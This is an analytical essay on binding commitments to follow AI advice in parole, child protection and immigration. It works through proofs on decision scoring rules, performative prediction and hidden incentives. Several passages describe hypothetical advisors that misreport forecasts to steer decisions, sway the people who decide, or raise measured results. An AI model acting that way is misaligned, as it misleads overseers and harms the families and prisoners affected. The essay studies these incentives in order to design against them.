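# How binding commitments to follow AI advice change what the advice optimizes

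## Binding advice, discretionary advice and what an advisor is rewarded for

Courts, lenders, hospitals and welfare agencies often consult software before they decide something about a person, such as whether to investigate a family or hold a parole hearing. In discretionary adoption, an official may reject any recommendation, and the burden of doing so is light enough that officials sometimes do. An institution makes a binding commitment when it decides in advance to carry out the recommendations without judging each one. These commitments can come from laws, internal rules or habit.

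Suppose a child protection agency has used an AI system for two years to recommend which reports of maltreatment to investigate, and its caseworkers have followed about nine recommendations in ten. The agency now announces that it will carry out every recommendation, without changing the software. If the system is a fixed formula that nobody revises, it will go on recommending the same things. If it keeps learning from the results of its recommendations, or a vendor retrains it on them every quarter, the announcement has changed the data it learns from and perhaps also what earns it a high score. Whether its recommendations change then depends on what the score measures, how far into the future it counts results, and who else gains from it.

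### Four degrees of commitment

The strictest form is a law that forbids officials to override the system's recommendation. Louisiana has had one since August 2024. In 2025, ProPublica and Verite News described two prisoners with the same "moderate" score from TIGER, the state's tool for estimating the risk that a prisoner will reoffend. At Alonzo Allen's hearing in 2021, a parole board member asked him whether the tool might be wrong about him, his warden praised his work in prison, and the board voted unanimously to free him. Calvin Alexander, 70 and nearly blind, was preparing for a hearing in September 2024 when he learned by letter that he no longer qualified, because the new law excludes everyone scored moderate or high. The law doesn't bind the board when the score is low, so a prisoner with a low score can get a hearing and still be refused parole. *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human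 Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (EconoTimes, 2026) describes a similar bar in Australia, where aged care assessors cannot replace their tool's result even when they judge it clinically inappropriate.

A milder form is a default that officials may depart from if they write down why. The UK Home Office uses a tool called IPIC to recommend which immigration cases staff should act on next. According to Privacy International's *Automating the hostile environment*, a campaign group's reading of documents it obtained, officials must explain a rejection but not an acceptance, and they have longer to change a rejection than an acceptance. The *Decision notice* (2024) from the ICO, the UK's information regulator, records the Home Office's own account that it encourages staff to reject unsuitable recommendations and that an accepted one takes effect only after someone enters it in the main casework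 system. The two accounts are compatible. Writing down reasons takes a few minutes, and how much that time matters depends on the backlog.

Penalising staff who depart from the advice is a harsher measure. They can still lawfully reject it, but doing so counts against them in an appraisal or exposes them to blame if the case later goes wrong. A target for acceptances would have this effect. The Home Office told the ICO that it sets no targets for acceptances or rejections, so on its account IPIC does not go this far.

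People may also follow advice out of habit, when no rule requires it. ProPublica found that before Louisiana changed its law, some board members already refused parole to everyone with a moderate or high score, while Tony Marabella, a former judge on the same board, cared more about what a prisoner had accomplished. For prisoners whose cases went to the members who always refused, such a score had the same effect as a legal bar on parole. This habit overlaps with automation bias, the tendency to follow automated advice even when other available information shows it is wrong.

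Commitment can also be partial. Dixon (2026), in *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty*, gives the AI's recommendation a weight between 0 (ignoring the AI) and 1 (full delegation), and gives the remaining weight to an independently checked alternative. This suits an investment portfolio, which can be divided. A single parole decision can't be, but over a thousand cases the compliance rate, the share of recommendations that staff carry out, is a rough equivalent.

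### Why the rule and the compliance rate differ

To describe how an office's practice can differ from its written rules, Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. In their model, a superior and a subordinate both investigate a set of possible projects. The superior learns what the projects are worth with probability *E*, and the subordinate with probability *e*. If the subordinate is informed, he proposes the project he prefers. The superior chooses her own favourite if she is also informed, and otherwise accepts his proposal, since choosing without information would be worse. The subordinate therefore determines the decision with probability (1 − *E*)*e*, even though he has no formal authority.

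If software replaces the subordinate and always has a recommendation, *e* is 1. When an overloaded official fully examines only one case in ten, the software decides the other nine, regardless of the formal rules. If the official would have chosen differently in a fifth of all cases, they override 0.1 × 0.2, or 2 percent, of the recommendations. A diligent official who fully examines four cases in five and disagrees with one recommendation in forty also overrides 2 percent (0.8 × 0.025). Both offices report 98 percent compliance, so the figure alone cannot show which of them has a working check on the software.

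Another reason to distrust such counts is that, according to Aghion and Tirole, subordinates do not bother to propose what they expect the boss to refuse. Software can show the same pattern without anticipating refusal. If training rewards acceptance, the recommendations will drift toward what staff already approve, and overrides will fall with no gain in quality.

The model also covers partial commitment. Aghion and Tirole describe "contingent delegation", in which reversing a decision places some burden on the superior, who does it only when the gain is larger than the burden. Having to give written reasons is a small burden of this kind, and a black mark on an appraisal is a large one. In the model, the superior also receives the gain. A caseworker who overrides advice bears the burden while the gain goes mostly to the client, which makes overrides rarer in an agency than in the model.

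One argument for giving up the right to overrule is that, in the same model, the subordinate then works harder to find things out, because nobody will throw the work away. An AI system doesn't choose how hard to work, so the extra effort would have to come from its vendor. Xu (2024), in *Persuasion, Delegation, and Private Information in Algorithm-Assisted Decisions*, has an argument that fits software better. Suppose an agency thinks an investigation is worthwhile once the chance of harm passes 30 percent, while the caseworker, who has to do the investigating, waits for 50. After seeing the score, both put the chance at 40. If the caseworker's private knowledge can only move that figure to 35 or 45, he will never investigate, though the agency would always want him to, so the agency does better by acting on the score directly. If his knowledge can move it to 20 or 70, the two would agree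 either way, and the agency does better by leaving the decision to him. Xu proves that, in general, handing the decision to a person helps exactly when the agency would decide the same way if it knew what the person knows. Requiring a human in the loop in every case therefore makes some decisions strictly worse.

This is a good argument, but it assumes that the agency designs the algorithm in its own interest. It may not apply to a system that someone else built, or to one that keeps training on what happens after its recommendations.

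### What "the advice optimizes" means

Training a machine-learning system changes its many adjustable numbers, a little at a time, in directions that raise a score. Saying that advice optimizes something means that training kept the adjustments that raised it. The score might be agreement with past decisions, accuracy of forecasts, acceptance by staff, or a later result such as fewer repeat reports of harm. An adjustment that raises one of these scores may not raise the others, and the designers' intentions affect the advice only so far as the chosen score reflects them.

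The usual way to reward forecasts is with a proper scoring rule, a formula that gives forecasters their best score, on average, when they state the probabilities they believe. One such rule sets the penalty as the squared difference between the stated probability and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A forecaster who believes the chance is 70 percent and reports 0.7 expects an average penalty of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7², or 0.21. Reporting either 0.9 or 0.5 would raise the expected penalty to 0.25, so the honest report is better. But the rule's guarantee assumes that the forecaster cannot change the chance of the event. If the forecaster could raise that chance to 90 percent, an honest report would have an expected penalty of only 0.09.

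Computer scientists call the points a system receives after each action its reward. The discount factor sets how much later reward counts. With a factor of 0.9, a point at the next step is worth 0.9 now, and a point two steps later is worth 0.81. With a factor of 0, only the present case counts, so a recommendation that sacrifices something today to make staff more compliant tomorrow earns no reward for that later compliance.

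A discount factor of 0 doesn't guarantee that a system will act as if only immediate reward matters. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, tested this with a game in which a learner plays against its own previous move. Cooperating loses half a point now and gains one point in the next round, so it is worthwhile only for a learner whose discount factor exceeds one half. They set the factor to 0, and ordinary learners almost never cooperated, as expected. Then they added population-based training, an outer loop that runs many learners side by side and periodically replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best. With large populations, the learners often cooperated. The reward and discount factor were the same, but the outer loop kept the learners that were doing well, and those tended to be ones whose earlier moves had raised their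 current reward. Q-learning, a different method, kept cooperating 80 to 90 percent of the time in three of five runs without an outer loop.

The learner in the main version of this game had a single adjustable number, so it could not plan or deceive. I think this makes the result more useful here than one from a more capable system, because selection alone was enough to produce it.

Krueger and colleagues call an incentive for a behaviour present when the behaviour would raise the system's score, revealed when the system would learn it given enough capacity and training, and pursued when the system actually does it. In this technical sense, a system can have an incentive for a behaviour it has not learned. The outer loop in their simulated news recommender increased accuracy and also shifted users' interests further, but the extra shift appeared only among learners that were right more than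 60 percent of the time. An agency that tests a weak system and finds no sign of influence has therefore learned little about how a stronger successor would behave.

### Whose incentive

Some systems are not optimized for any reward. The Home Office told the ICO that IPIC applies written rules and that nobody trains it, and ANAO, Australia's national audit office, also describes the aged care tool as a rules-based algorithm. Making such a tool's advice binding cannot train it to give different advice, but it can change how the people around it behave.

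A vendor earns money from sales and renewals, so its horizon is long whatever discount factor its engineers choose. If it tries several versions of a product and keeps the one that clients renew, it is running an outer loop much like the one in the cooperation game. Vendors also shape advice without such a loop. Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, compared a version of Meta's Llama model before and after alignment training, the stage at which a developer tunes a model toward chosen values, and found that the later version was much less able to change its recommendation when the context justified a change. Park calls the result "stacked delegation", in which the organisation hands judgement to a system whose limits the vendor has set. Clients can rewrite their prompts and staff can disregard the answer, but a binding commitment removes the second option.

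The operator, meaning the agency that runs the system, may care about cost, speed or avoiding blame. Patrick McMath, who sponsored Louisiana's law, argued that it would make parole more efficient by clearing unrealistic petitions, although ProPublica noted that the board's caseload had already fallen 40 percent between 2016 and 2023. Staff who enter data also have their own motives. A caseworker who cannot override a score can still decide how to fill in an ambiguous field, and under a legal bar this may be the last decision where their judgement can affect the outcome.

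### Three things an advisor can influence

The most obvious thing for an advisor to influence is the outcome it is scored on. A system that scores well when families do not come back to the agency's attention could recommend help that works, or whatever makes later trouble less visible. Binding commitments can also keep errors out of the record. A prisoner denied parole because of a score cannot show, on parole, that the score was wrong. ProPublica counted 714 parole hearings in Louisiana in the two years after Governor Jeff Landry took office, down from 1,785 in the two years before. The board attributes part of the fall to other causes, including an earlier reform that had used up the pool of eligible prisoners.

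An advisor can also raise its score by influencing the person who decides. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) offers a test for this kind of influence, using a recommender scored on clicks. The test is whether the number of clicks would change if the user saw the same post but held the opinions they would have formed after seeing a different one. If it would, the system can raise its score by changing the user's opinions. When the system advises an agency, the same test applies to the caseworker's beliefs. The advisor can influence these without lying. As *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026) points out, whoever controls which evidence and alternatives people see can shape a decision without any right to approve it.

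An advisor whose advice is binding can still try to influence which cases the commitment covers, where its thresholds lie, how the agency measures success, and whether the agency renews the arrangement. According to Xu, reports of child maltreatment in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, go to investigation automatically if they score above certain thresholds, and a social worker decides the rest. A slightly higher score can therefore take the decision away from the social worker. The wording before the Louisiana Legislature requires a low-risk rating from an instrument that the corrections secretary has approved, so an official can change who gets a hearing by changing the instrument.

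When staff have discretion, advice affects the outcome of a case only if they accept it. A recommendation they find absurd has no effect, and a system that learns from results learns partly what staff will accept. This restrains bad advice but also rewards persuasive advice. A commitment to follow the advice removes both effects. Within its scope, the caseworker's beliefs no longer affect what happens, so the system gains nothing by influencing them, and the recommendation becomes an action. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats recommending and executing as separate responsibilities because permission to act directly removes a chance for prior review.

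People still choose whether to make the commitment, how much it covers and when to end it. If it comes up for renewal every three years, persuasion still matters, but at the renewal, when a handful of managers review results that the system's own recommendations helped to produce. Renewal gives the vendor a contract, though a system with a discount factor of 0 and no outer loop may gain nothing from it.

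## Proofs about rewarding honest advice that will always be followed

An advisor that an agency always follows can defeat a proper scoring rule even if it cannot affect how well any option would work. Its report determines which option the agency tries, and the agency sees only that option's result.

Economists and computer scientists have proved many results about which payments keep an advisor honest when the advice will always be followed. Their models assume an expert who knows the payment formula and reports whatever earns the most on average. For a trained AI system, whose training score replaces the payment, the proofs show only which reports would raise that score.

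### The agency tests only what it chooses

Othman and Sandholm (2010), in *Decision Rules and Decision Markets*, used two options with true chances of success of 0.5 and 0.25 to show the problem. To apply their numbers to a familiar setting, suppose a child protection agency can offer a family either home visits, which have the 0.5 chance, or a parenting course, which has the 0.25 chance. The agency counts a success if nobody reports harm again within a year. The advisor knows both true chances and reports a chance for each option. The agency's decision rule, its fixed way of turning a report into an action, is to take the option with the higher reported chance.

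The agency then scores the advisor's forecast for the option it tried. The score is one plus the base-10 logarithm of the probability the advisor gave to the actual result, which is a proper scoring rule for any single event. If the advisor is honest about both options, the agency chooses the visits, and the score is 1 + log 0.5, about 0.70, whether they succeed or fail. If the advisor falsely reports 0.2 for the visits and truthfully reports 0.25 for the course, the agency chooses the course, and the expected score is 1 + 0.25 × log 0.25 + 0.75 × log 0.75, about 0.76. The agency never tries the visits, so it never scores the false forecast, and the family gets the option that is half as likely to work.

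The lie scores higher because the logarithmic score rewards predictability. A course that fails three times in four is easier to forecast than visits that fail half the time, and a course certain to fail would get the full score of 1. *Decision Scoring Rules*, by Oesterheld and Conitzer, gives a starker case using a common quadratic score. The best option leads to any of *m* outcomes with equal probability, and an honest forecast of it scores 1/*m* on average, while an honest forecast of a worse option that always produces the same bad outcome scores 1.

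Paying only for improvements on an earlier forecast doesn't help either. Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014), in *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making*, describe a company choosing between solar and wind power. Earlier experts have put the chance of profit at 2/3 for solar and 2/5 for wind. The last expert agrees about wind but believes that solar's chance is only 1/3. If this expert reports honestly, the company chooses wind, and the expert earns nothing because they left the wind forecast unchanged. If the expert corrects the solar forecast but also claims that wind is hopeless, the company builds solar, which the expert believes is the worse investment, and the expert expects to earn 2/9 of a point for the correction.

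Changing the formula cannot fully solve this. Othman and Sandholm proved that no score makes honesty about every option strictly best when the decision rule is deterministic, meaning that the same report always leads to the same action. For example, two advisors might agree that the visits have a 0.5 chance, while one gives the course 0.25 and the other gives it 0.10. An honest report from either leads the agency to choose the visits. Since both advisors expect the same results from the visits, any report that leads the agency to choose them has the same expected score for both advisors. If honesty were strictly best, the first advisor's honest report would need a higher expected score than the second's, and the second's would need a higher one than the first's, which is impossible.

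Every deterministic rule, however unusual, allows a pair like this. If each option has three possible success chances, there are nine combinations. Without such a pair, each chance for the visits could appear in at most one combination where the rule chooses the visits, and each chance for the course in at most one where it chooses the course. That covers at most six combinations, but the rule has to choose an option in all nine.

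### A payment that rises with success

Othman and Sandholm also considered a weaker goal, that the advisor should lead the agency to the best option and be honest about that one. If the agency always takes the best-looking option, even this is impossible with a score that would stay the same if "success" and "failure" swapped labels. They proposed a score that treats the two results differently. An advisor who reports *p* for the chosen option receives f(*p*) = 1 − (1 − *p*)² after a success and g(*p*) = −*p*² after a failure.

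If the advisor believes the chance is really *q*, the expected payment is *q*(2*p* − *p*²) − (1 − *q*)*p*², which simplifies to 2*qp* − *p*². This is highest, at *q*², when *p* equals *q*. Honest advice therefore earns 0.25 when the agency chooses the visits, while steering it to the course earns at most 0.0625. Exaggerating the course's chance to 0.6, so that the agency picks it, would lose 0.06 on average. An ordinary quadratic score gives *q*² + (1 − *q*)² for an honest forecast, which is as much for certain failure as for certain success, so the repair drops the second term.

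The advisor still has no reason to be accurate about the option the agency rejects. Reporting 0.1 for the course earns the advisor the same reward as reporting 0.4. That may not matter to an agency that only wants to choose well, but it matters to one that wants to know how close the choice was, or whether to keep funding the course.

### Selling the advisor shares in the result

Under this repair, a success pays the advisor 2*p* more than a failure does. The contract is equivalent to selling the advisor 2*p* shares, each worth one point if the option succeeds, for a total price of *p*². The price per additional share starts at zero and rises steadily, reaching half a point when the advisor owns one full share. An advisor who thinks the option has a 0.5 chance of success stops buying there, and one who thinks the chance is 0.25 stops at half a share, so the size of the purchase reveals the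 belief.

Oesterheld and Conitzer proved that, apart from degenerate cases, every payment scheme that keeps an always-followed advisor honest works the same way, however many outcomes there are: the agency gives or sells the advisor shares that pay in proportion to how good the result is, on terms that don't depend on which option the advisor recommends. Giving away a fixed number of shares is enough to give the advisor an incentive to recommend the best option. Offering more shares at rising prices also makes the advisor reveal how good a result it expects.

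No such scheme can strictly reward honesty about any feature of the recommended option's results beyond their expected value. Suppose one programme helps every child a little, while another helps most children a lot but seriously harms a few, and the two are equally good on average. If an honest forecast of one paid more than an honest forecast of the other, the advisor would still prefer the better-paying programme after it became slightly worse. To prevent this, the scheme must pay the same for honest reports whenever the averages match. Oesterheld and Conitzer also prove that an advisor who gets the average right and the details wrong has the same expected payment as one who gets everything right. An agency can therefore pay for the best recommendation and its expected value, but not also for a truthful estimate of how often the programme will do serious harm. It can still pay for forecasts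 of facts that the recommendation does not affect, such as the contents of the agency's own private records.

The theorem also constrains an agency with several advisors. If any of them might change the decision, none may profit when the project fails, so an agency using shares has to forbid bets against its own choice. It also has to pay people who turn out to have contributed nothing. Someone who agrees with the current forecast can expect to earn zero in an ordinary forecasting contest, but a scheme that strictly rewards honest decision advice gives that person a positive expected payment. Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest setting the size of each contract in advance, based on how much the agency would pay to learn what that advisor knows.

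Chen and colleagues recommend the simplest form of share, which pays a single expert a percentage of the profit, and they show who can use payments of this general kind. The decision maker's preferences must fit a convex utility function over probabilities, which covers anyone who maximises an average. Under such preferences, choosing at random never beats the best single option. An agency that would rather draw lots between two equally needy families than pick one does not have such preferences, so no payment based on results could reliably produce the recommendation it wants.

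### What else the shares reward

In these models, the advisor can affect the outcome only through the recommendation. But outside the models, an advisor with shares gains from anything that raises the measured result. This is an inference from the proofs, not part of them, though a small change to the example shows it.

Suppose home visits prevent further harm in half of the families, and the visiting nurse reports all the harm that continues. The recorded success rate is then 50 percent. The course prevents harm in only a quarter of the families, but nobody enters the home afterwards and half of the remaining harm goes unreported, so its recorded success rate is 62.5 percent. Under Othman and Sandholm's payment, recommending the visits earns 0.25 and recommending the course earns about 0.39. The advisor is honest about the recorded success rate, which is what the agency pays for, but the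 agency sends families to the option that protects fewer children. A caseworker with discretion might have asked why the course's recorded success rate was so high.

The advisor may also have influence apart from its recommendation. The same software may write follow-up letters to families, or its vendor may design the form staff use to record new reports of harm, and either can affect the number that determines the payment. An advisor scored on accuracy would gain by moving results toward its forecast (discussed in the next section), while a shareholder gains by moving them up, whatever the forecast.

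That isn't always bad. If the measure captures what the agency cares about, a vendor with shares has good reason to fix software faults and train staff well. Chen and colleagues mention earlier work by Shi and colleagues on forecasters who can affect the events they predict, which designs scores to reward only helpful actions. Such scores still depend on a measure of helpfulness that the forecaster cannot corrupt.

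### Sometimes taking the other option

An agency that wants honest forecasts for every option can stop always choosing the option with the best forecast. Chen and colleagues proved that a forecasting market in which anyone's report might affect the decision needs a positive chance of taking each option. They also proved that with a single expert, the exceptions to this requirement are too rare to be useful. They call the rule for paying forecasters a decision scoring rule. In its simplest version, the agency scores the forecast for the option it took and divides that score by the probability it had assigned to taking that option.

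Suppose the agency takes the best-looking option 90 percent of the time and the other 10 percent. With honest reports, it divides the score for the visits by 0.9 and the score for the course by 0.1. This cancels the chance that each option is chosen, so the advisor expects the full score for both, which is 0.699 + 0.756 = 1.455 under the logarithmic rule. If the advisor reports 0.2 for the visits, the agency will probably choose the course, but this no longer helps the advisor. The expected score for the course is still 0.756, but the expected score for the visits drops to 0.602, so the total falls to 1.358.

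Chen and colleagues compare this to a teaching assistant who has time to grade only one question on each exam. If students know which questions the assistant is likely to pick, they neglect the rest. If any question might be picked, and unlikely ones count for proportionally more, students do best by studying all of them.

Choosing the worse option 10 percent of the time keeps the advice honest, but it lowers families' expected chance of success from 0.5 to 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.25, or 0.475, which means an expected 25 fewer successes per thousand families. The agency can reduce the loss by choosing the worse option only 1 percent of the time, but then it has to multiply that option's score by 100. An honest forecast of a course that goes on to fail would earn about 87 points, on a contract worth 1.455 on average. Wang and Pfeiffer (2023), in *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision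 Rules in Decision Markets*, list this variance in payments and the large worst-case losses for whoever pays among the main drawbacks of randomizing. Wang (2020), in *Implementing Securities Based Decision Markets with Stochastic Decision Rules*, describes insurance that moves the payment risk to a third party, but it doesn't help families assigned the worse option.

The advisor must also believe that the agency will act on the random draw, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The agency can read the forecasts before it sets each option's chance of being drawn, as long as every chance is above zero, and then score the forecasts using those chances. But it must carry out whichever option is drawn, even one that everyone expects to do worse. An advisor who doubts that it will has no reason to forecast that option carefully. Few parole boards or hospitals could promise to carry out their worst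 options if they were drawn.

Ordinary discretion is a poor substitute for the lottery. Staff who override one recommendation in ten do give other options a chance, but nobody knows the probability in any particular case, so the agency cannot divide the reward by it. The overrides also depend on the advice, since people tend to reject what looks absurd. The agency can also use a deliberate lottery to measure how good the advice is, as discussed later with other procedures.

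### Advisors with a stake in the decision

The proofs so far assume that the advisor cares only about the payment. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) drops that assumption. In its example, a mayor will hold a ceremony in the park unless rain looks likely, in which case she will rent a banquet hall. The weather forecaster is related to the hall's owner and may get a small kickback.

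Suppose the mayor rents the hall if the reported chance of rain is at least 40 percent, the forecaster believes it is 30 percent, and the penalty is the squared error. The forecaster's expected penalty is 0.21 for reporting 30 percent and 0.22 for reporting 40 percent. A proper scoring rule penalizes only large lies heavily, and this lie only has to be large enough to reach the threshold, so the forecaster gains by lying if a kickback is worth more than 0.01 points.

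Boutilier's compensation rule deducts from the forecaster's pay whatever he gains from the decision. If the mayor rents the hall, she subtracts the value of the kickback, so only the ordinary score influences the report. Boutilier proved that every payment that restores honesty in this setting must include such a deduction. The forecaster doesn't need to know the mayor's threshold in advance, as long as the mayor promises to make the right deduction for whatever she decides.

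The main difficulty is knowing how much to deduct. If the mayor knows each of the forecaster's interests only to within a range of width δ, the forecaster can gain at most 2δ by lying, or δ if the mayor picks the same relative point in every range. These lies tend to occur near the threshold, where the mayor is almost indifferent between the park and the hall, and Boutilier uses this to limit how much she can lose. Getting the forecaster to take part can also be expensive. A forecaster who expects the mayor to rent the hall anyway would rather say nothing than accept a deduction. To prevent this whatever the forecaster expects, the mayor may have to pay as much as the full difference in value, to the forecaster, between his favourite and least favourite decisions. Boutilier concludes that the mayor should look for experts whose interests are small or close to her own, or who have no choice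 about taking part.

A compensation rule could work well for a vendor that charges a fee for each investigation its software recommends, since the fee is in the contract. It would be much harder to price the vendor's interest in renewal or in extending the commitment to more cases. Boutilier also assumes that the decision has no effect on the event. Whether it rains doesn't depend on where the ceremony takes place, so the mayor can always check the forecast. His rule addresses the advisor's stake but does not solve the problem of untested options.

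### Two advisors scored against each other

*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) gets around the impossibility result for symmetric scores by using two or more advisors. Each receives its own accuracy score minus the average score of the others. The payments always add up to zero, so an option that is easier to predict raises every advisor's accuracy score equally and benefits none of them. When the advisors disagree about an option, the agency believes the more favourable forecast.

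In the family example, suppose both advisors report 0.2 for the visits so that the agency will choose the course. Each gets a net score of zero, but the joint lie is unstable. If one advisor switches to the true figure of 0.5, the agency believes it and chooses the visits, and that advisor expects to gain 0.699 − 0.602 = 0.097 at the other's expense. Overselling also fails, because an advisor who reports 0.6 for the course can get it chosen but expects to lose about 0.11 to a rival who reports the true 0.25.

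Hudson proved that in every equilibrium, where no advisor can gain by changing only its own report, the agency takes its preferred option and all the advisors are honest about the full range of that option's possible results. This goes beyond what Oesterheld and Conitzer showed to be possible with one advisor. Hudson also proved that if the scoring treats all outcomes alike, only zero-sum scores can achieve this. The agency can average the forecasts instead of believing the more favourable one, but with three or more advisors, averaging needs extra conditions because one honest advisor may not be able to outweigh several who understate the best option.

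The scheme relies on the strong assumption that all the advisors know the true chances. The solar and wind example shows what can go wrong without it. An advisor who knows something about one option that its rival doesn't know expects to outscore its rival on that option, and so gains if the agency chooses it. The scheme also doesn't remove outside interests. Two systems from the same vendor would both serve the vendor by recommending whatever gets the contract renewed, even though their scores sum to zero.

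Hudson tested the idea by training small networks in an artificial world with eight actions and eight outcomes. He included each forecast's effect on the decision in the training signal, so that steering the decision would raise the score. With ordinary scoring, the networks became accurate about the actions that the simulated decision maker took, but their accuracy over all actions rose at first and then fell sharply, and the decision maker's results stopped improving. With zero-sum scoring, both measures of accuracy and the decision maker's results kept improving. Zero-sum training also reduced steering in networks that had already learned it, and one version did so faster than removing the reward for steering. Because Hudson deliberately built the incentive to steer into the training, the experiment is evidence that zero-sum scoring works against that incentive, but it provides little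 evidence about how often ordinary training would create it.

Hudson prefers this approach to shares because the agency doesn't have to write down a formula for what it values. That advantage is smaller than it looks, because an agency paying out on shares only has to rate the actual result afterward. Under Hudson's scheme, it has to compare forecasts of everything that might happen under each option, which is hard for a person when the outcomes are complicated. His criticism of randomizing is more convincing. People often cannot commit to taking terrible options at random, and training with very small probabilities requires very large amounts of data. With competing advisors, the agency can restrict any lottery to the options it would be willing to try and still make honesty about those options strictly best.

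Oesterheld and Conitzer mention a simpler division of labour for cases where one expert knows the best action. That expert recommends an action and receives shares. A second expert forecasts the results of the recommended action and receives an ordinary accuracy score. This is safe because the forecaster can no longer change the choice. In an agency, this would mean keeping the forecaster from influencing the recommendation and both experts from influencing the result.

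### Forecasting something other than the result

Wang and Pfeiffer keep the deterministic decision rule and change what the advisors forecast. The agency needs its own information related to how well an option would work, such as an independent assessor's reading of the file. It asks the advisors to predict that reading and scores their predictions against it. Because the reading already exists, the agency can score the predictions whichever option it takes, so the advisors gain nothing by steering the decision.

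In the simulations, the agency's signal is positive two times in three for an option that would succeed and one time in three for an option that would fail. An advisor who gives the visits a 0.5 chance of success should therefore predict a positive signal with probability 0.5, and one who gives the course a 0.25 chance should predict it with probability 0.42. An agency that knows how reliable the signal is can calculate the chances of success from these predictions. Three simulated advisors and a simulated decision maker learned to do this over about five million rounds, and eventually chose as well as a statistical model that had all of their information.

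An agency without a signal of its own can get one by giving an advisor a share of the profit, or by paying two advisors for agreeing with each other and penalizing them for agreeing blindly. In every version, the signals must be independent, and the people who supply them must not collude with the people who forecast them. The agency also has to report its own signal truthfully.

A weak signal gives the advisor only a weak incentive to be honest. In the simulated case, a lie about the chance of success moves the forecast of the signal by only a third as much, so a squared penalty is a ninth of what it would be if the agency could check the result itself. If the advisor is instead rewarded for predicting a human assessor's opinion, it is also rewarded for predicting the assessor's mistakes. An agency that always acts on those predictions will repeat the mistakes unless it compares the predictions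 with what later happens to families.

### Keeping the report out of its own grading

Language models now write advice in ordinary prose, and institutions may use another model to judge whether the advice was good. An advisor can then raise its score by writing a report that sways the judge, without changing the decision or the result. *Beyond Self-Resolution* (Della Penna, 2026) proposes a rule called settlement factorization. The report may influence the decision without limit, but once the decision is fixed, the report must have no further influence on the grade that determines the advisor's pay. For example, a company hiring a contractor to move its computer systems could read the contractor's plan when choosing whom to hire, then grade the work with hidden tests, without showing the plan to the grader.

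This does not replace the other schemes. Della Penna notes that when an institution always follows the advice and sees only the chosen option's result, the grade depends on the report however well the grader is shielded, because the report determines which result can be graded. The institution still needs a lottery, a proxy, competing advisors or some other device to give honesty an advantage, and his theorem shows how much of that advantage a leaky grading process can destroy.

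Suppose payments range over 100 points, and the report or a bias in the grader can shift the probability of any grade by at most 3 percentage points from what a clean process would give. This can lower the expected payment for an honest report by up to 3 points (100 × 0.03) and raise it for a lie by up to 3, so honesty loses at most 6 points of its advantage over the best lie. If the advisor also gains 5 points from a particular decision, honesty is certain to pay best only if its advantage under a clean process is more than 11 points.

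An institution whose scheme gives honesty an advantage of only 8 points could guarantee honesty by tripling all the payments. The advantage would rise to 24 points and the possible loss to leakage would rise to 18, while the advisor's outside gain would stay at 5, so the advantage would exceed the other two combined. If the advantage had started at 5 points, no increase in payments would guarantee honesty, because the possible loss started at 6 and would grow in proportion. The institution would have to reduce the report's influence on the grading. For example, regrading a random half of the cases by a process that never sees the report would cut the possible loss from 6 points to 3.

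## Forecasts that can make themselves accurate

A forecast can change the chance of the event it describes, but the payment schemes in the previous section mostly assume that an advisor affects events only by changing which option the agency takes. If a video site's software predicts that a visitor will like a video and therefore displays it prominently, the visitor is more likely to watch it. A forecast can also make itself inaccurate, as when a navigation service predicts light traffic on a road and drivers crowd onto it. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) gives both examples and calls a forecast performative if it influences what it predicts.

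According to *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine*, a forecast fulfils itself when people find it credible enough to use, they use it, the system they work in responds, and the predicted event follows. A binding commitment makes staff act even on forecasts they don't believe, so more forecasts can fulfil themselves.

### When an honest forecast exists

If stating a forecast changes the chance of the outcome, an honest forecast is a fixed point, meaning that the stated chance equals the chance that results from stating it. A forecaster therefore can't be honest just by reporting what they believed beforehand. Suppose an employment service gives clients more help the better their forecasts are. A forecast of 50 percent is honest if it leaves the client with a 50 percent chance of finding work, but a forecast of 80 percent is not honest if it results in a 74 percent chance.

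The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that accurate public forecasts of the economy were impossible because people would react to them. As Hardt and Mendler-Dünner recount, Grunberg and Modigliani answered him in 1954, as did Herbert Simon, by proving that some forecast will be accurate even after people react to it, provided the result changes continuously with the forecast. Simon's argument can be drawn on a square graph, with the forecast on the horizontal axis and the resulting chance of the event on the vertical axis. An unbroken line from the left edge to the right edge must meet the diagonal, where the forecast equals the resulting chance. The proof fails only if the line has a break, because it could then jump over the diagonal.

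Binding rules with cut-offs can cause that kind of jump. Suppose a child protection agency must visit every family whose forecast chance of harm is at least 40 percent, and a visit lowers the true chance from 50 percent to 20. A forecast below 40 leaves the chance at 50, and a forecast of 40 or more lowers it to 20, so no forecast can match the chance that results from it. If caseworkers could depart from the cut-off, visits might become gradually more common as forecasts rose, so that some forecast would be accurate.

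*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) proves that an algorithm can make calibrated forecasts despite such jumps if it may randomize them. For these families, it could report just under 40 percent two times in three and just over 40 percent otherwise. Harm would follow 50 percent of the lower forecasts and 20 percent of the higher ones, so 40 percent of cases overall. The forecasts would be calibrated in the sense that events given about a 40 percent chance happen about 40 percent of the time. But neither forecast would be right for the families who received it, and identical families would be treated differently by chance.

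### How extra weight changes the best-scoring forecast

An example with invented numbers shows how commitment can lead a forecaster to make dishonest forecasts. A client of the employment service has an even chance of finding work. The software forecasts a chance *p*, and the service gives this forecast a weight *s* between 0 and 1, which makes the true chance 0.5 + *s*(*p* − 0.5). At a weight of 0 the forecast has no effect, and at a weight of 1 the true chance equals *p*. For any weight below 1, the only honest forecast is 0.5.

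The expected squared error is the sum of two parts. The first is the squared gap between the forecast and the true chance, (1 − *s*)²(*p* − 0.5)². The second is the unpredictability of the event, 0.25 − *s*²(*p* − 0.5)². Moving the forecast away from 0.5 therefore makes it less accurate about the chance but makes the event easier to predict. The total is 0.25 + (1 − 2*s*)(*p* − 0.5)², so the gain in predictability outweighs the loss of accuracy when *s* is greater than one half.

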